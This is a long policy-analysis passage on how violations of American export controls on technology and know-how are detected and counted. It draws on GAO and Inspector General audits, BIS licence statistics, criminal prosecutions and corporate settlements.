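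A second possibility is that many transfers are exempt. Signs of this would be investigators repeatedly closing files because no licence was needed, or a jump in cases after a government extended its rules even though people behaved as before. Héau and Brockmann collected 22 cases of missile-related violations or risks, which involved only four exporting states. Most prosecuted cases with public information involved American companies or were prosecuted by the United States. Héau and Brockmann attribute this partly to broader American rules, such as those on deemed exports, and partly to greater American efforts to prosecute and publicise cases. The concentration of cases in the United States is therefore poor evidence that Americans break the rules more often.

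If detection is weak, violations should tend to surface late or by luck, and each new source should turn up cases that the others missed. Public documents often lack the information needed to test this. Reports on one American software conviction, for example, name the agencies that investigated but not how the violations were detected. It is also hard to infer the number of violations from a count of zero prosecutions. As of December 2019, Bauer and Bromley had found no prosecution of an intangible transfer violation by any EU member state. If there had been 100 violations, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of prosecution, the chance of seeing no prosecutions would have been about 37 per cent. With 300 violations, it would have been about 5 per cent.

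Governments can also record few cases because they give enforcement low priority, even where they could detect violations. Bauer and Bromley describe a feedback loop in customs work, in which few cases lead managers to give export controls little attention, so staff gain little experience and find fewer cases. Germany, the EU's largest exporter, generally had only a double-digit number of criminal proceedings a year for all export-control violations, including those involving physical goods. Britain had cut its enforcement staff along with the rest of its civil service. A backlog of credible leads that nobody followed up would be the clearest evidence of low priority. A rise in cases after a government created a specialised unit would be more ambiguous, since the unit might also be better at finding violations.

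Finally, authorities may know of violations and deal with them out of public view or under other laws. Bauer and Bromley report that Britain handled most of its export-control enforcement with warning letters, often for missing or incomplete documents. Spanish police who stopped machine tools bound for Iran relied on smuggling and money-laundering charges. Norway expelled a professor, and an appeal court later judged the professor's research collaboration to be an unlicensed transfer of knowledge. Prosecution totals would exclude the British letters and the Norwegian expulsion, and a search limited to export-control statutes might not find the Spanish charges. Researchers could look for these cases in ministry reports and court files, but they would have much more trouble counting violations known only to intelligence services, which may prefer monitoring and disrupting a transfer to seeing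 it prosecuted, partly to protect their sources.

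## Licence figures and government audits

The file for each deemed-export licence application records who would see the technology, what the technology is and how officials decided. Auditors have examined these files repeatedly since 2000, but the files cover only employers that applied for a licence.

### Licences and the people who might need them

GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Export Controls* (2002) that the Commerce Department approved 822 deemed-export licences and rejected three in fiscal year 2001. The approvals made up almost a tenth of all the export licences the department approved that year.

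| Nationality | Deemed-export licences approved, fiscal year 2001 |
| --- | --- |
| China | about 600 |
| Russia | 77 |
| Iran | 19 |
| India | 11 |
| Syria | 3 |
| Israel, Iraq and Pakistan | 1 each |
| 29 other countries | about 110 |

The rounded figures are calculated from GAO's percentages, and the others come from Commerce's written reply to GAO. About 90 per cent of the licences concerned electronics, computers, or telecommunications and information security. Commerce pointed out that citizens of close allies seldom need a licence, so the table is dominated by countries that worry the government. It is therefore poor evidence of how much controlled technology foreigners of each nationality see.

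The following year, the Bureau of Industry and Security approved 777 licences of all kinds for China, of which 40 per cent, or about 310, were for deemed exports. That is roughly half the Chinese figure for 2001. The totals don't show whether companies hired fewer Chinese engineers, a rule change freed some technology from licensing, more employers neglected to apply, or the two agencies counted differently.

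The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) later published separate deemed-export statistics, and its *Deemed Export Licensing Archive* goes back to 2014. Other licence figures leave out deemed exports, which readers can easily miss. The worldwide total of 39,045 applications in BIS's *Analysis of U.S. Trade with Taiwan, 2022* excludes them, as does the table of Chinese licence outcomes in *BIS Best Data Practices*, published by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. A law of August 2025 requires yearly reports to Congress on certain applications, but according to Export Compliance Daily's *Lawyer* (2025), these cover only recipients who are in arms-embargoed countries and also on one of two BIS lists of restricted parties. An ordinary foreign employee of an American company would rarely meet both conditions.

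Commerce approved more than 99 per cent of the deemed-export applications that it either approved or rejected in 2001. That rate excludes applications returned without a decision, so it makes the review look less strict than it was. In fiscal year 2002, across all exports, BIS denied 206 applications and returned 1,826, or about one in six of all applications. Almost every approved deemed-export licence also had conditions attached, and Defense Department officials told GAO that they would have recommended rejecting many of the applications without them. The protection the licences gave therefore depended on whether employers obeyed the conditions.

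Comparing the number of licences with the number of foreigners who might need one can be misleading. In 2000, Commerce's Inspector General, the department's internal auditor, concluded that compliance appeared lax, and pointed out that the number of foreign workers who could enter on specialist visas far exceeded the number of deemed-export licences employers had applied for. GAO later found that in fiscal year 2001 at least 15,000 people already in the United States from countries of concern had changed to H-1B status, which allows specialised employment, for work related to science and technology. That is about 18 people for each licence. GAO's *Export Controls* (2022) reports more than two million foreign students and scholars at American universities in 2019, which makes the disproportion look greater still.

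None of these ratios is a violation rate. The two million include vocational students and exchange visitors who teach, and most university research is exempt. Many of the 15,000 workers probably handled nothing that needed a licence. Indian, Pakistani and Israeli citizens could see some controlled technology under a licence exception, and an employer could keep a foreign engineer off controlled projects. The licences are also hard to match with people. One licence could cover ten or more workers and usually lasted two years, so someone working lawfully in 2001 might have been covered by a licence from 2000. On the other hand, the 15,000 exclude workers who already had a visa when they arrived from abroad, so some people who needed a licence may be missing from the count.

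The number of people working without a required licence depends on what share of the 15,000 worked with technology that needed one, and nobody has published that share. For illustration, suppose the 822 licences covered two people each, or 1,644 in all, and that all of them were among the 15,000. If 10 per cent of the 15,000 had worked with such technology, there would have been enough licences for everybody who needed one. If 60 per cent had, more than 7,000 people would have been working without one. To find the actual share, an auditor would have to learn what each person could open, read and discuss. Comparing the number of licences with the number of people still gives a reason to investigate, which is how GAO used the comparison.

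### What the auditors examined

GAO's staff worked on the 2002 report from November 2001 to August 2002. They analysed Commerce's licensing database and obtained the immigration data. They also interviewed agents in all eight of Commerce's enforcement field offices, and officials of 11 companies with deemed-export licences and 15 that employed foreigners without one. Their work mainly tested whether Commerce could notice violations.

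Commerce looked systematically for unlicensed transfers by screening visa applications. In fiscal year 2001 its analysts screened about 54,000 applications from American posts abroad and sent 160 possible cases to the field offices, whose agents could then visit the employer and ask whether it should have applied for a licence. The results might have given a rough measure of how often suspected cases turned out to be violations, but the field offices had no mechanism for reporting them to headquarters, and officials could not give GAO complete information on what had become of the 160. They promised a tracking system by the end of 2002. The screening also missed the 15,000 people who had changed status inside the country, because Commerce did not receive their applications. Commerce replied that many H-1B holders work in fields such as fashion modelling and accounting, but GAO had already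 excluded those fields from its count.

GAO then examined the licence conditions. Commerce and the Defense Department kept lists of 12 standard conditions. Typical conditions barred foreign employees from using high-performance computers unmonitored, helping to design computers above a set performance level, or seeing technical data on advanced microprocessors. Many licences stated that Commerce would monitor compliance, and officials at the Defense and State Departments assumed it did. Commerce staff said they rarely visited companies to check, and the companies confirmed this. In practice, Commerce headquarters checked whether each company had submitted its written security procedures.

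Commerce officials said they did no more monitoring because it ranked below tasks such as counterterrorism and because licensing assumes that companies are honest. Their enforcement staff could not tell whether a semiconductor's features were smaller than a licence allowed, and nobody could verify what a foreign employee and a colleague had said to each other. The officials also said that almost all the foreign workers planned to stay in the United States, but they had no data on how many went home. In its formal reply, Commerce said its monitoring was effective but conceded that it could not fully monitor all the conditions and that the conditions needed to be more realistic. GAO found no evidence that Commerce selected companies and visited them to check compliance. The officials' interviews are more persuasive than the department's letter on whether the monitoring was effective, because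 the officials were admitting a weakness in their own work.

In 2004 the Offices of Inspector General of several departments, including Homeland Security, which joined that year, reviewed the release of controlled technology to foreigners under the dual-use and arms rules. According to NAFSA, an association of international educators, Commerce's Inspector General published a report on 31 March and warned in its title that the deemed-export rules might not keep sensitive technology from foreigners in the country. The Inspector General wanted BIS to consider a person's country of birth, so an engineer born in Iran who had become a Canadian citizen would have counted as Iranian. BIS asked for public comment on this in 2005, met strong opposition from universities and companies, and dropped the idea in 2006.

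BIS instead appointed the Deemed Export Advisory Committee, chaired by Norman Augustine, a former head of the defence company Lockheed Martin. The committee concluded in December 2007 that the rule no longer served its purpose well. It favoured stricter control of a shorter list of technologies, and an assessment of a person's ties that went beyond their latest passport. BIS still uses the latest citizenship or permanent residency. Adopting the birthplace test might have raised the number of violations, and shortening the list might have lowered it, without anyone behaving differently. The dispute was about which releases should need permission, and counting breaches of the existing rule cannot settle that.

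When GAO reviewed the licence conditions again in 2011, about nine years after its first report, Commerce still had no programme for monitoring whether employers obeyed them, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Management Alert* (2023). A senior BIS official told the Inspector General in 2023 that the bureau had carried out all of GAO's 2002 recommendations and all but one from 2022, but the Inspector General did not verify this.

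The 2022 report concerns universities, where most foreign researchers work under the fundamental research exclusion. GAO interviewed enforcement officials at 15 field offices, five each from Commerce, the FBI and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). It chose offices that varied in region and in the number of universities nearby, and included some that had worked on recent cases. GAO states that the answers cannot represent all field offices. A restricted version of the report covers three questions, but the departments judged some of the material on enforcement difficulties and information-sharing too sensitive to publish. The public version covers only how the agencies chose universities to visit.

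| Agency | Visits to universities, fiscal years 2016–2020 | Basis for choosing them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commerce | 68 | No risk factors from headquarters; local knowledge and leads |
| ICE | 186 | Ranking of about 150 universities by one factor |
| FBI | No data | Reports to all field offices, based on one factor |

These were outreach visits, not inspections, and agents used them to describe threats and try to build relationships with university staff. For its sampling, GAO had identified 292 universities that each spent more than $15 million a year on research. Even if each Commerce visit had gone to a different one, Commerce would have reached fewer than a quarter of them in five years. Officials in three of the five Commerce offices said they lacked the analysts and tools to study risk systematically. Field staff could not open some of the classified systems that other agencies used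 to share intelligence. Commerce expected field staff to give priority to specific leads. This makes sense for an agency with few agents, but it means Commerce learns little about universities that have generated no leads.

GAO compiled ten possible risk factors, including a university's controlled equipment, its federal funding and its collaborations with foreign organisations of concern. All three agencies accepted GAO's recommendations. Better targeting would probably help them find more violations, but it would not measure how common violations are, for the reasons given in the last section.

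The same officials gave evidence for a different explanation of low counts. They told GAO that most university research falls outside export controls and that foreign adversaries mainly target the uncontrolled part. If they are right, much of what the government fears losing could be taken without a violation, and hiring more inspectors would not change that. GAO also quotes a 2006 report to Congress in which the counterintelligence community said it believed that a significant amount of protected technology leaves the country each year after foreigners receive it in the United States. That supports the opposite explanation, weak detection, but the passage states a belief and gives no figure. Both groups had sources that outsiders lack, but also an interest in wider powers or larger budgets.

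### The 2022 chip rules and the case for foreign talent

In October 2022 BIS restricted exports to China of advanced chips, the equipment for making them, and supercomputers. According to an alert from the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General, BIS added four entries to the control list, covering chips above certain performance thresholds, manufacturing equipment, computers that contain such chips, and related software. It also controlled technology and software for developing or producing semiconductors and supercomputers. Section 742.6(a)(6) of the EAR required a licence to export these items to China, and BIS would review applications for the four new entries with a presumption of denial. BIS exempted deemed exports and deemed re-exports from this licence requirement from 7 October 2022.

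If a Chinese engineer on a work visa joins an American chip design company, section 742.6(a)(6) allows the company to show him controlled designs without a licence. Either of them would need a licence to email the same designs to Shanghai. The exemption removes only this section's requirement, so the company may still need a licence if another control covers the same technology. If no other control does, BIS never learns of the release, and it does not appear in the licence statistics.

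BIS took this decision after deliberations with the National Security Council, and the Departments of Defense, State and Energy cleared it. The officials mainly argued that the national security benefit of access to foreign engineers outweighed the risk that Chinese nationals working in the United States would unlawfully pass technology to China. Licensing could slow hiring and damage the technological lead that the controls were supposed to protect. The export-control statute requires the government to evaluate how its controls affect American leadership in science and technology.

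The Inspector General's staff came across the exemption while auditing BIS's work on China, and they issued the alert on 4 October 2023, before finishing the audit. They objected that BIS, which remained responsible for preventing illegal transfers to China, was relying in part on companies to track who had access without assessing whether the companies' internal processes worked. They did not dispute the policy, but they asked BIS to consider a plan for reducing the risk.

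BIS asked for public comments on the exemption later that month. Most commenters supported it, saying a licence requirement would hamper recruitment, force companies to remove experienced staff and disrupt projects. BIS kept the exemption and at first declined to draw up a plan, partly because of these comments. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *BIS' Export License Approval Process Reduces Risk of Threats* (2024) points out that the comments mainly addressed whether the exemption should exist. BIS had not asked whether it should do anything else about the risk.

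Officials defended their reliance on companies by saying that employers have good commercial reasons to guard their designs, and generally vet staff, restrict access and require confidentiality agreements. They also said that the government screens visa applicants for concerns about illicit technology transfer, and that an employee could still illegally send a file to China even if the employer had a licence.

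The commercial argument is stronger here than it was for the companies in the Bucy report that sold know-how for cash, because a company gains nothing when an employee takes its designs. But a company will spend on security only what its own losses justify, and some of the harm from a leak may fall on the country. Visa screening takes place before an employer assigns a new engineer to projects. A licence cannot physically stop a theft, but the application gives officials the engineer's résumé and publications and identifies the technology involved, and they can attach conditions or refuse. The record of unmonitored conditions since 2002 suggests that this advantage was smaller in practice.

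Both sides had plausible arguments, but neither the alert nor the audit contains the numbers needed to decide between them: estimates of how much American companies gain from Chinese engineers and how often such engineers pass on controlled designs. BIS was arguing about whether to require licences, whereas the Inspector General was asking whether BIS knew if the companies' safeguards worked. Senior officials acknowledged that BIS had no programme to assess them. BIS eventually agreed in August 2024 to take further steps, and planned more outreach to the affected companies. Outreach can explain the rules, but BIS would still have to examine a company's access records to learn who had opened which file.

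The 2024 audit also covered licence approvals for China. Among all 189,814 export licence applications decided between October 2017 and September 2022, the auditors found 17,801 approvals for China, including those for Hong Kong after late December 2020. They drew a stratified random sample of 76. For each, they verified the item's classification, the names and addresses, the stated use, the buyer's status on restricted lists and the advice of other departments, and interviewed the officer responsible. None of the 76 approvals was contrary to the regulations.

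The auditors reported this with a margin of error of zero, which is too confident. If they had used a simple random sample, finding no errors in 76 files would still have been compatible with an error rate of about 3 per cent at 90 per cent confidence, or roughly 530 of the 17,801 approvals. They tested whether officers had followed the rules and did not visit China to see what buyers had done with the items. Within those limits, the audit is good evidence that officers seldom approved a licence improperly.

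The auditors could draw a random sample of 76 from 17,801 files on licensed exports, but there is no list of unlicensed releases, such as an engineer opening a design for a colleague. Their one firm finding therefore concerned licensed exports, and for unlicensed releases they could say only that BIS lacked assurance. The closest substitute for a list of releases would be a list of employers or foreign workers. BIS could choose chip companies at random and examine their access logs, staff records and project assignments. That might produce the first defensible estimate of how many companies had let controlled files reach people who should not have had them.

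### What BIS is able to check now

BIS has grown considerably, but its licensing staff has not. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) shows that the bureau's funding roughly doubled between fiscal years 2013 and 2024, while its funded positions rose from 403 to 585. More than half of the new positions went to an office that protects American communications supply chains, which is separate from export control. Enforcement grew from 171 positions to 247. Licensing had 217 positions in 2013 and 218 in 2024, although applications rose by about half, from 24,782 in 2013 to 37,943 in 2023.

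BIS last produced a bureau-wide workforce plan in 2016, and GAO found no mention of it in budget requests after fiscal year 2017. When the auditors asked for the analysis behind a newer staffing estimate, BIS did not supply the model it had used. The auditors also found continuing problems with licence conditions. Defense officials identified seven licences from which they said BIS had removed conditions that the departments had already agreed. BIS acknowledged doing so in five cases and described those conditions as redundant or irrelevant. The Defense officials had learned of the removals only when they looked up old licences as precedents for new applications.

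More recent reports describe slower licensing but more enforcement staff. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says in its *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025 that it processed about 30,500 applications in calendar year 2025, taking 62 days on average. The average was 38 days in 2023, according to *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026) by the US-China Business Council, a group of companies that want quicker decisions, even though BIS processed nearly 20 per cent fewer applications in 2025 than in 2023. BIS mentions a 43-day government shutdown, but it also reports an average of 60 days for 2024, so most of the slowdown came earlier. The law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026) also describes significant staff turnover. Meanwhile, the *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) requested $303 million, including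 what it called the largest funding increase in the bureau's history, and BIS reports adding many enforcement staff in 2026.

More staff will not necessarily mean more scrutiny of know-how, because BIS checks on exporters' customers mainly by verifying shipped items. Of the 1,840 end-use checks it completed in fiscal year 2025, 1,786 were post-shipment verifications, in which an officer visits the foreign recipient to see whether an exported item is there and being used properly. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) examines these visits for China and Hong Kong. Between fiscal years 2020 and 2024, BIS selected 642 of more than 9.3 million exports for a visit, or about one in 14,600.

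That ratio makes coverage look worse than it was, since most exports need no licence and specialists select the shipments that worry them most. The auditors found 99 of the 642 checks still open in BIS's system. Nobody had carried out 23 of these, which covered goods worth about $1.75 million in total. Most of the other 76 visits had taken place, but specialists had not rated the results and sent them to a supervisor in time, and half of those files had been open for more than a year. As a result, specialists had not put the Chinese parties from 13 unsatisfactory checks on a watch list or opened preliminary investigations in five cases. BIS's managers learned of the backlog from the auditors, because the system sent no reminders and supervisors had to look through the records one by one.

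These lapses occurred in the part of enforcement where officials have the most evidence to check. Each export had a declaration, a named recipient and an address in China or Hong Kong, and an officer could still ask to see the machine even if the visit was a year late. When a company in California shows a design to a foreign engineer, BIS has no shipment to select for a check and no customer abroad to visit.

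## Prosecutions, settlements and voluntary disclosures

Court opinions and settlement papers give the most detailed accounts of unlicensed transfers of know-how, often including who noticed the transfer and how. These accounts are highly selective, because a transfer enters the public record only after somebody has noticed it and a prosecutor or regulator has decided to act openly. The selection of cases in this section also favours well-documented ones, and most are American.

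### Three criminal cases

The most fully documented case is that of John Reece Roth, a professor of electrical engineering at the University of Tennessee. *USA v. John Roth, et al* (2011), an opinion of the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit, describes how the Air Force hired Atmospheric Glow Technologies, a small company in Knoxville, to develop plasma actuators for military drones. These devices use electrically charged gas to control airflow over a wing. Roth owned a small share of the company and consulted on the project. His former student Daniel Sherman was one of the company's principals. Roth signed a subcontract acknowledging that the second phase of the work was subject to export controls.

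Roth wanted two graduate students on the project: Truman Bonds, an American, and Xin Dai, a Chinese citizen. Sherman objected to Dai, so they agreed that Bonds would handle the controlled data at the company while Dai worked at the university without seeing it. The separation soon proved impractical. According to *Why the Professor Went to Prison* (Golden, 2012), the students began sharing reports in July 2005 with Roth and Sherman's approval.

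The university learned of this about ten months later because Roth proposed replacing Dai, who was about to finish his doctorate, with Sirous Nourgostar, an Iranian student. When Sherman refused, Roth complained to the university's export-control officer, Robin Witherspoon. He argued that a Chinese student had already worked on the project for a year, so an Iranian should not be a problem. Witherspoon concluded that the data was controlled and warned Roth, who was leaving for a lecture tour in China, not to take anything from the project with him. While he was travelling, the university informed the company, the FBI, customs and the State Department.

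Roth had taken to China a printed weekly report, a flash drive with more reports, and a laptop containing a separate proposal with controlled information from Boeing. Nobody opened the electronic files there. But his email was not working, so he asked Dai to send him a draft paper containing project data through a Chinese professor's email address. Customs agents met him in Detroit on his way home and photocopied his papers, and FBI agents seized the laptop and flash drive in Knoxville.

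In September 2008 a jury convicted Roth on all 17 counts, 15 of them for exporting defence articles and services without a licence. He was sentenced to four years in prison (U.S. Department of Justice, *Retired University Professor Sentenced to Four Years in Prison*) and began serving the sentence in 2012 after losing his appeals. Sherman testified against him but still received 14 months. The company pleaded guilty to ten counts and sought bankruptcy protection. Prosecutors did not charge the university, which had reported the matter. The Air Force historian Kidwell, in *University professor is Arms Control Act violator*, calls this the first conviction for a "deemed" export. According to Golden, as of 2012 Roth was also the only academic the government had prosecuted under the 36-year-old Arms Export Control Act.

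On appeal, Roth argued that the project's data was not technical data because the next tests would use a commercially available aircraft rather than a military one. The Sixth Circuit rejected this, holding that the rules apply at every stage of a project whose final aim is a military drone. Roth had also argued that the research was in the public domain, and this claim had some basis. Golden notes that at least half a dozen countries were studying plasma actuators and that the arms regulations did not mention them by name. But the Air Force had restricted this contract because it was part of a weapons programme.

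A criminal conviction requires that the defendant broke the act "wilfully", and the court also had to decide what that means. Roth argued that prosecutors had to prove he knew the items were on the munitions list. The court held that they only had to prove he knew his conduct was unlawful, and it approved jury instructions under which an honest mistake was a defence. Prosecutors could meet that standard because Sherman and Witherspoon had warned Roth, and his contract contained a warning too. A professor who had never discussed export controls with anyone would have been much harder to convict. He might also have escaped notice, since the university began asking questions only after Roth himself complained.

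Officials found the second case themselves. Sixing Liu, a Chinese citizen, worked for the defence contractor L-3 Communications in New Jersey. The Japan Times' *Chinese sentenced for military data theft* (2013) describes how he took to China thousands of files on defence systems, including a tiny gyroscope that lets drones, missiles and rockets reach their targets without satellite guidance. In November 2010, customs officers at Newark found the files on his personal computer when he returned from a trip on which he had spoken at a technical conference. Bauer and Bromley consider such a discovery extremely unlikely without intelligence or a planned operation. By then, the files had already left the country. In March 2013 a judge sentenced Liu to five years and ten months in prison.

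Wei Sun, a Chinese-born American citizen, had been an engineer at the missile maker Raytheon for about ten years when, in December 2018, he told the company that he planned to take his work laptop abroad. Citing the criminal complaint, ClearanceJobs' *Engineer violates ITAR and gets arrested* (2020) reports that security staff told him this would break export-control law, but he took the laptop anyway. It says he connected to the company network from abroad on 7 January 2019 and resigned by email.

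Company security staff questioned Sun when he came home. According to Quartz's *Raytheon engineer arrested for taking US missile defense secrets to China*, he first said he had visited only Singapore and the Philippines, then admitted he had taken the laptop to China. ClearanceJobs reports that the laptop contained at least five controlled documents. FBI agents arrested him on 23 January, and he later pleaded guilty to one count. According to Censer (2020), *Former Raytheon engineer sentenced to prison*, he was sentenced to 38 months on 18 November 2020. Quartz reported that court documents referred to classified files, but the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Raytheon Engineer Sentenced for Exporting Sensitive Military Related Technology to China* describes the data as unclassified.

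As an American citizen, Sun could read these files without a licence, but he broke the law by taking them abroad without one. If he had left the laptop at home and explained the guidance system from memory to somebody in China, that would also have been an unlicensed export, but Raytheon would have had no laptop to examine for evidence.

In all three cases, the authorities obtained the evidence after the traveller had returned to the United States. The convictions establish that controlled files left the country, but they are much weaker evidence of what anyone in China learned from them. Nobody opened the electronic files that Roth carried, and the court documents in Sun's case did not show that he had worked with Chinese intelligence. William Mackie, who prosecuted both men, told Quartz that somebody could copy a computer left in a hotel room without the owner knowing. He was speaking generally,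 but that risk explains why the law punishes carrying such files and why the damage is hard to assess afterwards.

### Settlements with companies

Regulators can penalise a company without proving to a jury that anyone broke the law wilfully. In a typical settlement, the company pays a civil penalty and promises better compliance, and most of the facts remain the government's allegations. A settlement is therefore weaker evidence than a conviction about what an individual knew. Settlements are better evidence about ordinary business mistakes, which rarely lead to prosecution.

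The clearest deemed-export example is Intevac, a company in Santa Clara, California. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2014) fined it $115,000 for five violations, including the release of controlled manufacturing technology to a Russian engineer at its American site. The company had given him a login and password that let him view and print drawings on its server. Export Law Blog objected that the rule then in force defined a release by acts such as visual inspection, which did not include handing over a password. This was a fair criticism of the old wording, but the current rule on passwords has largely settled the question.

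The Bureau of Industry and Security applies the same principle abroad. In another case that it settled, it charged Technetics Group Singapore over manufacturing instructions for metal bellows used in chip-making equipment. The company had released them to two Chinese nationals in 2007 and 2008. It needed permission because the technology had come from the United States.

In 2021 Honeywell, which makes aircraft parts and engines, agreed to pay the State Department $13 million to settle 34 charges. European Sanctions' *US State Dept agrees $13m settlement with Honeywell International* (2021) reports that the company had sent drawings and engineering prints for aircraft, military electronics and gas turbine engines to Canada, Ireland, Mexico, China and Taiwan. According to TWZ's *Honeywell fined millions over exporting sensitive info on F-22, F-35 and more*, Honeywell told the government in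 2016 about 71 drawings it had exported between July 2011 and October 2015. Two years later, it disclosed a second set of similar violations. Its compliance staff were evidently able to find and report such exports by then, but the first disclosure had not stopped the exports.

Honeywell and the State Department disagreed about how much harm the exports had done. Defense News' *Honeywell fined 13 million for defense export violations* (2021) reports the department's allegation that some of them harmed national security. Honeywell acknowledged the allegation but replied that the technology was commercially available worldwide and that it had shared no detailed manufacturing or engineering expertise. Honeywell was distinguishing a drawing from the skill needed to make the part, but a print showing the dimensions of a casting saves a foreign manufacturer some work even if it doesn't explain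 how to pour the metal. Both parties had an interest in the dispute, since Honeywell wanted to minimise the harm and the department wanted to justify the penalty.

3D Systems prints parts to order, and its staff routinely emailed customers' design files to its Chinese subsidiary to prepare price quotes. The company then backed up the emails to a server in Germany, which led to more unlicensed exports. Héau and Brockmann also describe alleged releases to an Indian and a British citizen employed in the United States, and a re-export from China to Taiwan. The alleged violations ran from 2012 to 2019.

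The 3D Systems case began with a voluntary disclosure by a customer of its subsidiary, rather than by the company itself, and an outreach visit from a federal agent. Investigators from the Defense Department, NASA and the Commerce Department then uncovered the rest. In 2023 the company accepted penalties of up to $27 million in three agreements. The documents contain no sign that anyone meant to help a foreign missile programme.

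Two larger settlements followed in 2024. Boeing agreed to pay $51 million over 199 alleged violations. In some of these, employees in China downloaded technical data from a company library between 2013 and 2017. RTX, Raytheon's parent company, agreed to pay $200 million over 750 alleged violations, including some in which employees took company laptops to countries under American arms embargoes, much as Sun had. The State Department said both companies had voluntarily disclosed all the alleged violations.

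Another large penalty involving know-how came in July 2025. Cadence Design Systems, which makes chip-design software, had dealt with China's National University of Defense Technology, which used the alias Central South CAD Center. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), in its annual report for fiscal year 2025, values the hardware, software and semiconductor design technology involved at about $45 million. Cadence agreed to a civil penalty of $95.3 million, half of it suspended until the company had paid its criminal penalty, and a court fined it $78.5 million. The landmark cases that BIS describes from early 2026 concern manufacturing equipment, in the case against Applied Materials, and servers, in the case against three Super Micro executives.

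### The cases side by side

The table also includes two criminal cases that involved other routes. Su Bin admitted conspiring with Chinese military officers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Conspired to Hack into U.S. Defense Contractors’ Systems Sentenced*. BIS's annual report includes the case of Yuksel Senbol, who passed Air Force technical data to a foreign national.

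| Case and year of outcome | What left | Route | How it came to light | Years from first act to outcome | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Roth, 2009 | Drone research data | Students' access, carried files, email | University told the authorities | 4 | 48 months in prison |
| Liu, 2013 | Gyroscope and other defence files | Carried computer | Airport search | At least 2 | 70 months in prison |
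| Intevac, 2014 | Manufacturing drawings | Password for a foreign employee | Unclear | Unclear | $115,000 |
| Su Bin, 2016 | Military technical data | Hacking | Unclear | 8 | 46 months in prison |
| Sun, 2020 | Missile guidance data | Carried laptop | Employer questioned him | 2 | 38 months in prison |
| Honeywell, 2021 | Engineering prints | Drawings sent abroad | Self-disclosure | 10 | $13 million |
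| 3D Systems, 2023 | Aerospace design files | Email, server, foreign employees' access | Customer's disclosure and agent's visit | 11 | Up to $27 million |
| Boeing, 2024 | Military technical data | Included downloads by staff in China | Self-disclosure | 11 | $51 million |
| RTX, 2024 | Technical data and goods | Included carried laptops | Self-disclosure | 7 | $200 million |
| Senbol, 2024 | Air Force technical data | Passed to a foreign national | Unclear | Unclear | 15 months in prison |
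| Cadence, 2025 | Chip-design software, hardware and technology | Exports to a university under an alias | Unclear | 10 | $95.3 million civil, $78.5 million criminal |

Three of the six company cases began with the company's own disclosure, and a fourth began partly with a customer's. A company or university supplied at least part of the first information in six of the seven cases where the channel is known, and only Liu's began with officials alone. The authorities seem to depend heavily on what employers notice and choose to report. The sample may exaggerate this, because the cases were selected for good documentation and disclosures produce many records.

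Most of the companies that reported themselves are also very large. Honeywell, Boeing and RTX can employ people to search their records for past exports. Atmospheric Glow had 25 employees, and a company that size may have nobody to do this. The absence of small firms among the self-disclosed cases is therefore poor evidence that small firms comply.

The cases against individuals who carried files ended within two to four years, while the company settlements with known dates took seven to eleven. Part of this gap comes from counting from the first act in a long series. Even so, Honeywell took about five years to report its earliest drawings, and the settlement came about five years after that. Settlements in a given year can therefore concern conduct from a decade earlier, and a recent fall in violations would take just as long to show up in the settlement record.

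The penalties are smaller than they first appear. Honeywell's comes to about $380,000 per charge, and Boeing's and RTX's to roughly $260,000 per alleged violation. The State Department also suspended $5 million of Honeywell's penalty, $24 million of Boeing's and $100 million of RTX's, on condition that the companies spend the money on compliance. A company that deliberately sold valuable know-how could easily earn more than penalties of this size. For companies that made mistakes, the cost of outside audits and the threat of losing export privileges probably matter more. The department considered barring Honeywell from arms exports but decided against it.

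### What universities report

In 2024 BIS reviewed the violations that universities had disclosed over the previous ten years. Export Compliance Daily's *Trends in University Disclosures Include Possible Entity List Violations, Biohazards, BIS Says* summarises the results. The largest group, at least 12 disclosures, involved biological agents and other hazardous materials. At least nine concerned exports to organisations on the Entity List, a BIS list of foreign parties subject to special licence requirements.

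Another nine concerned possible deemed exports, mostly of technology for electronics, telecommunications and information systems, or aerospace and propulsion. In four, the university had released controlled technology to Iranian nationals. BIS found that most of the universities had not understood the deemed-export rules, and that weak internal controls and training had contributed.

Nine disclosures in ten years is very few. Even if all of them came from the 292 universities with substantial research budgets that GAO identified, each university would have made one disclosure every 324 years on average. The fundamental research exclusion explains some of this, since most university research needs no licence. But the causes BIS identified also suggest that some universities have never understood the rules well enough to recognise a violation and disclose it. The nine universities had at some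 point learned enough to see their mistakes, but the review cannot show how many others have not.

Fear of punishment is a less convincing explanation. In June 2024 BIS settled with Indiana University, which had illegally exported genetically modified fruit flies carrying a controlled toxin. The university had disclosed the exports itself, and BIS imposed no fine but required more training and other compliance measures. The flies were goods, so the case is only indirect evidence about know-how. But it fits what Golden reported in 2012, that the government relies on universities to disclose violations and usually only warns those that do.

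Leniency encourages reporting, which helps BIS learn about weak training it could not otherwise see. But deliberate offenders are unlikely to report themselves, so the nine cases would mostly be mistakes even if deliberate transfers were common.

### What the annual totals contain

The Bureau of Industry and Security counts 65 criminal convictions from its investigations in fiscal year 2025, with prison terms totaling 2,668 months. Courts sealed two of the sentencings, so 63 of the convictions have a published description. The bureau also completed 53 administrative actions and imposed $108 million in civil penalties. Very few of these cases involve know-how.

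| What the description mentions | Convictions, fiscal year 2025 |
| --- | --- |
| Guns, gun parts or ammunition | 28 |
| Technology or data (Senbol, Liming Li, Cadence) | 3 |
| Software among other equipment (Richard Shih) | 1 |
| Anything else, including aircraft parts, chemicals and money laundering | 31 |

By this count, intangible transfers account for between 5 and 6 per cent of the published convictions, or between 9 and 11 per cent without the gun cases. These figures are rough because BIS describes most cases in fewer than ten words, and a conviction for shipping electronic components could also have involved emailed specifications. The list covers only convictions from BIS investigations, so it leaves out cases such as Sun's, which the FBI investigated, and arms settlements, which the State Department handles separately. There is no comparable breakdown of all American export cases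 from which to calculate a national share.

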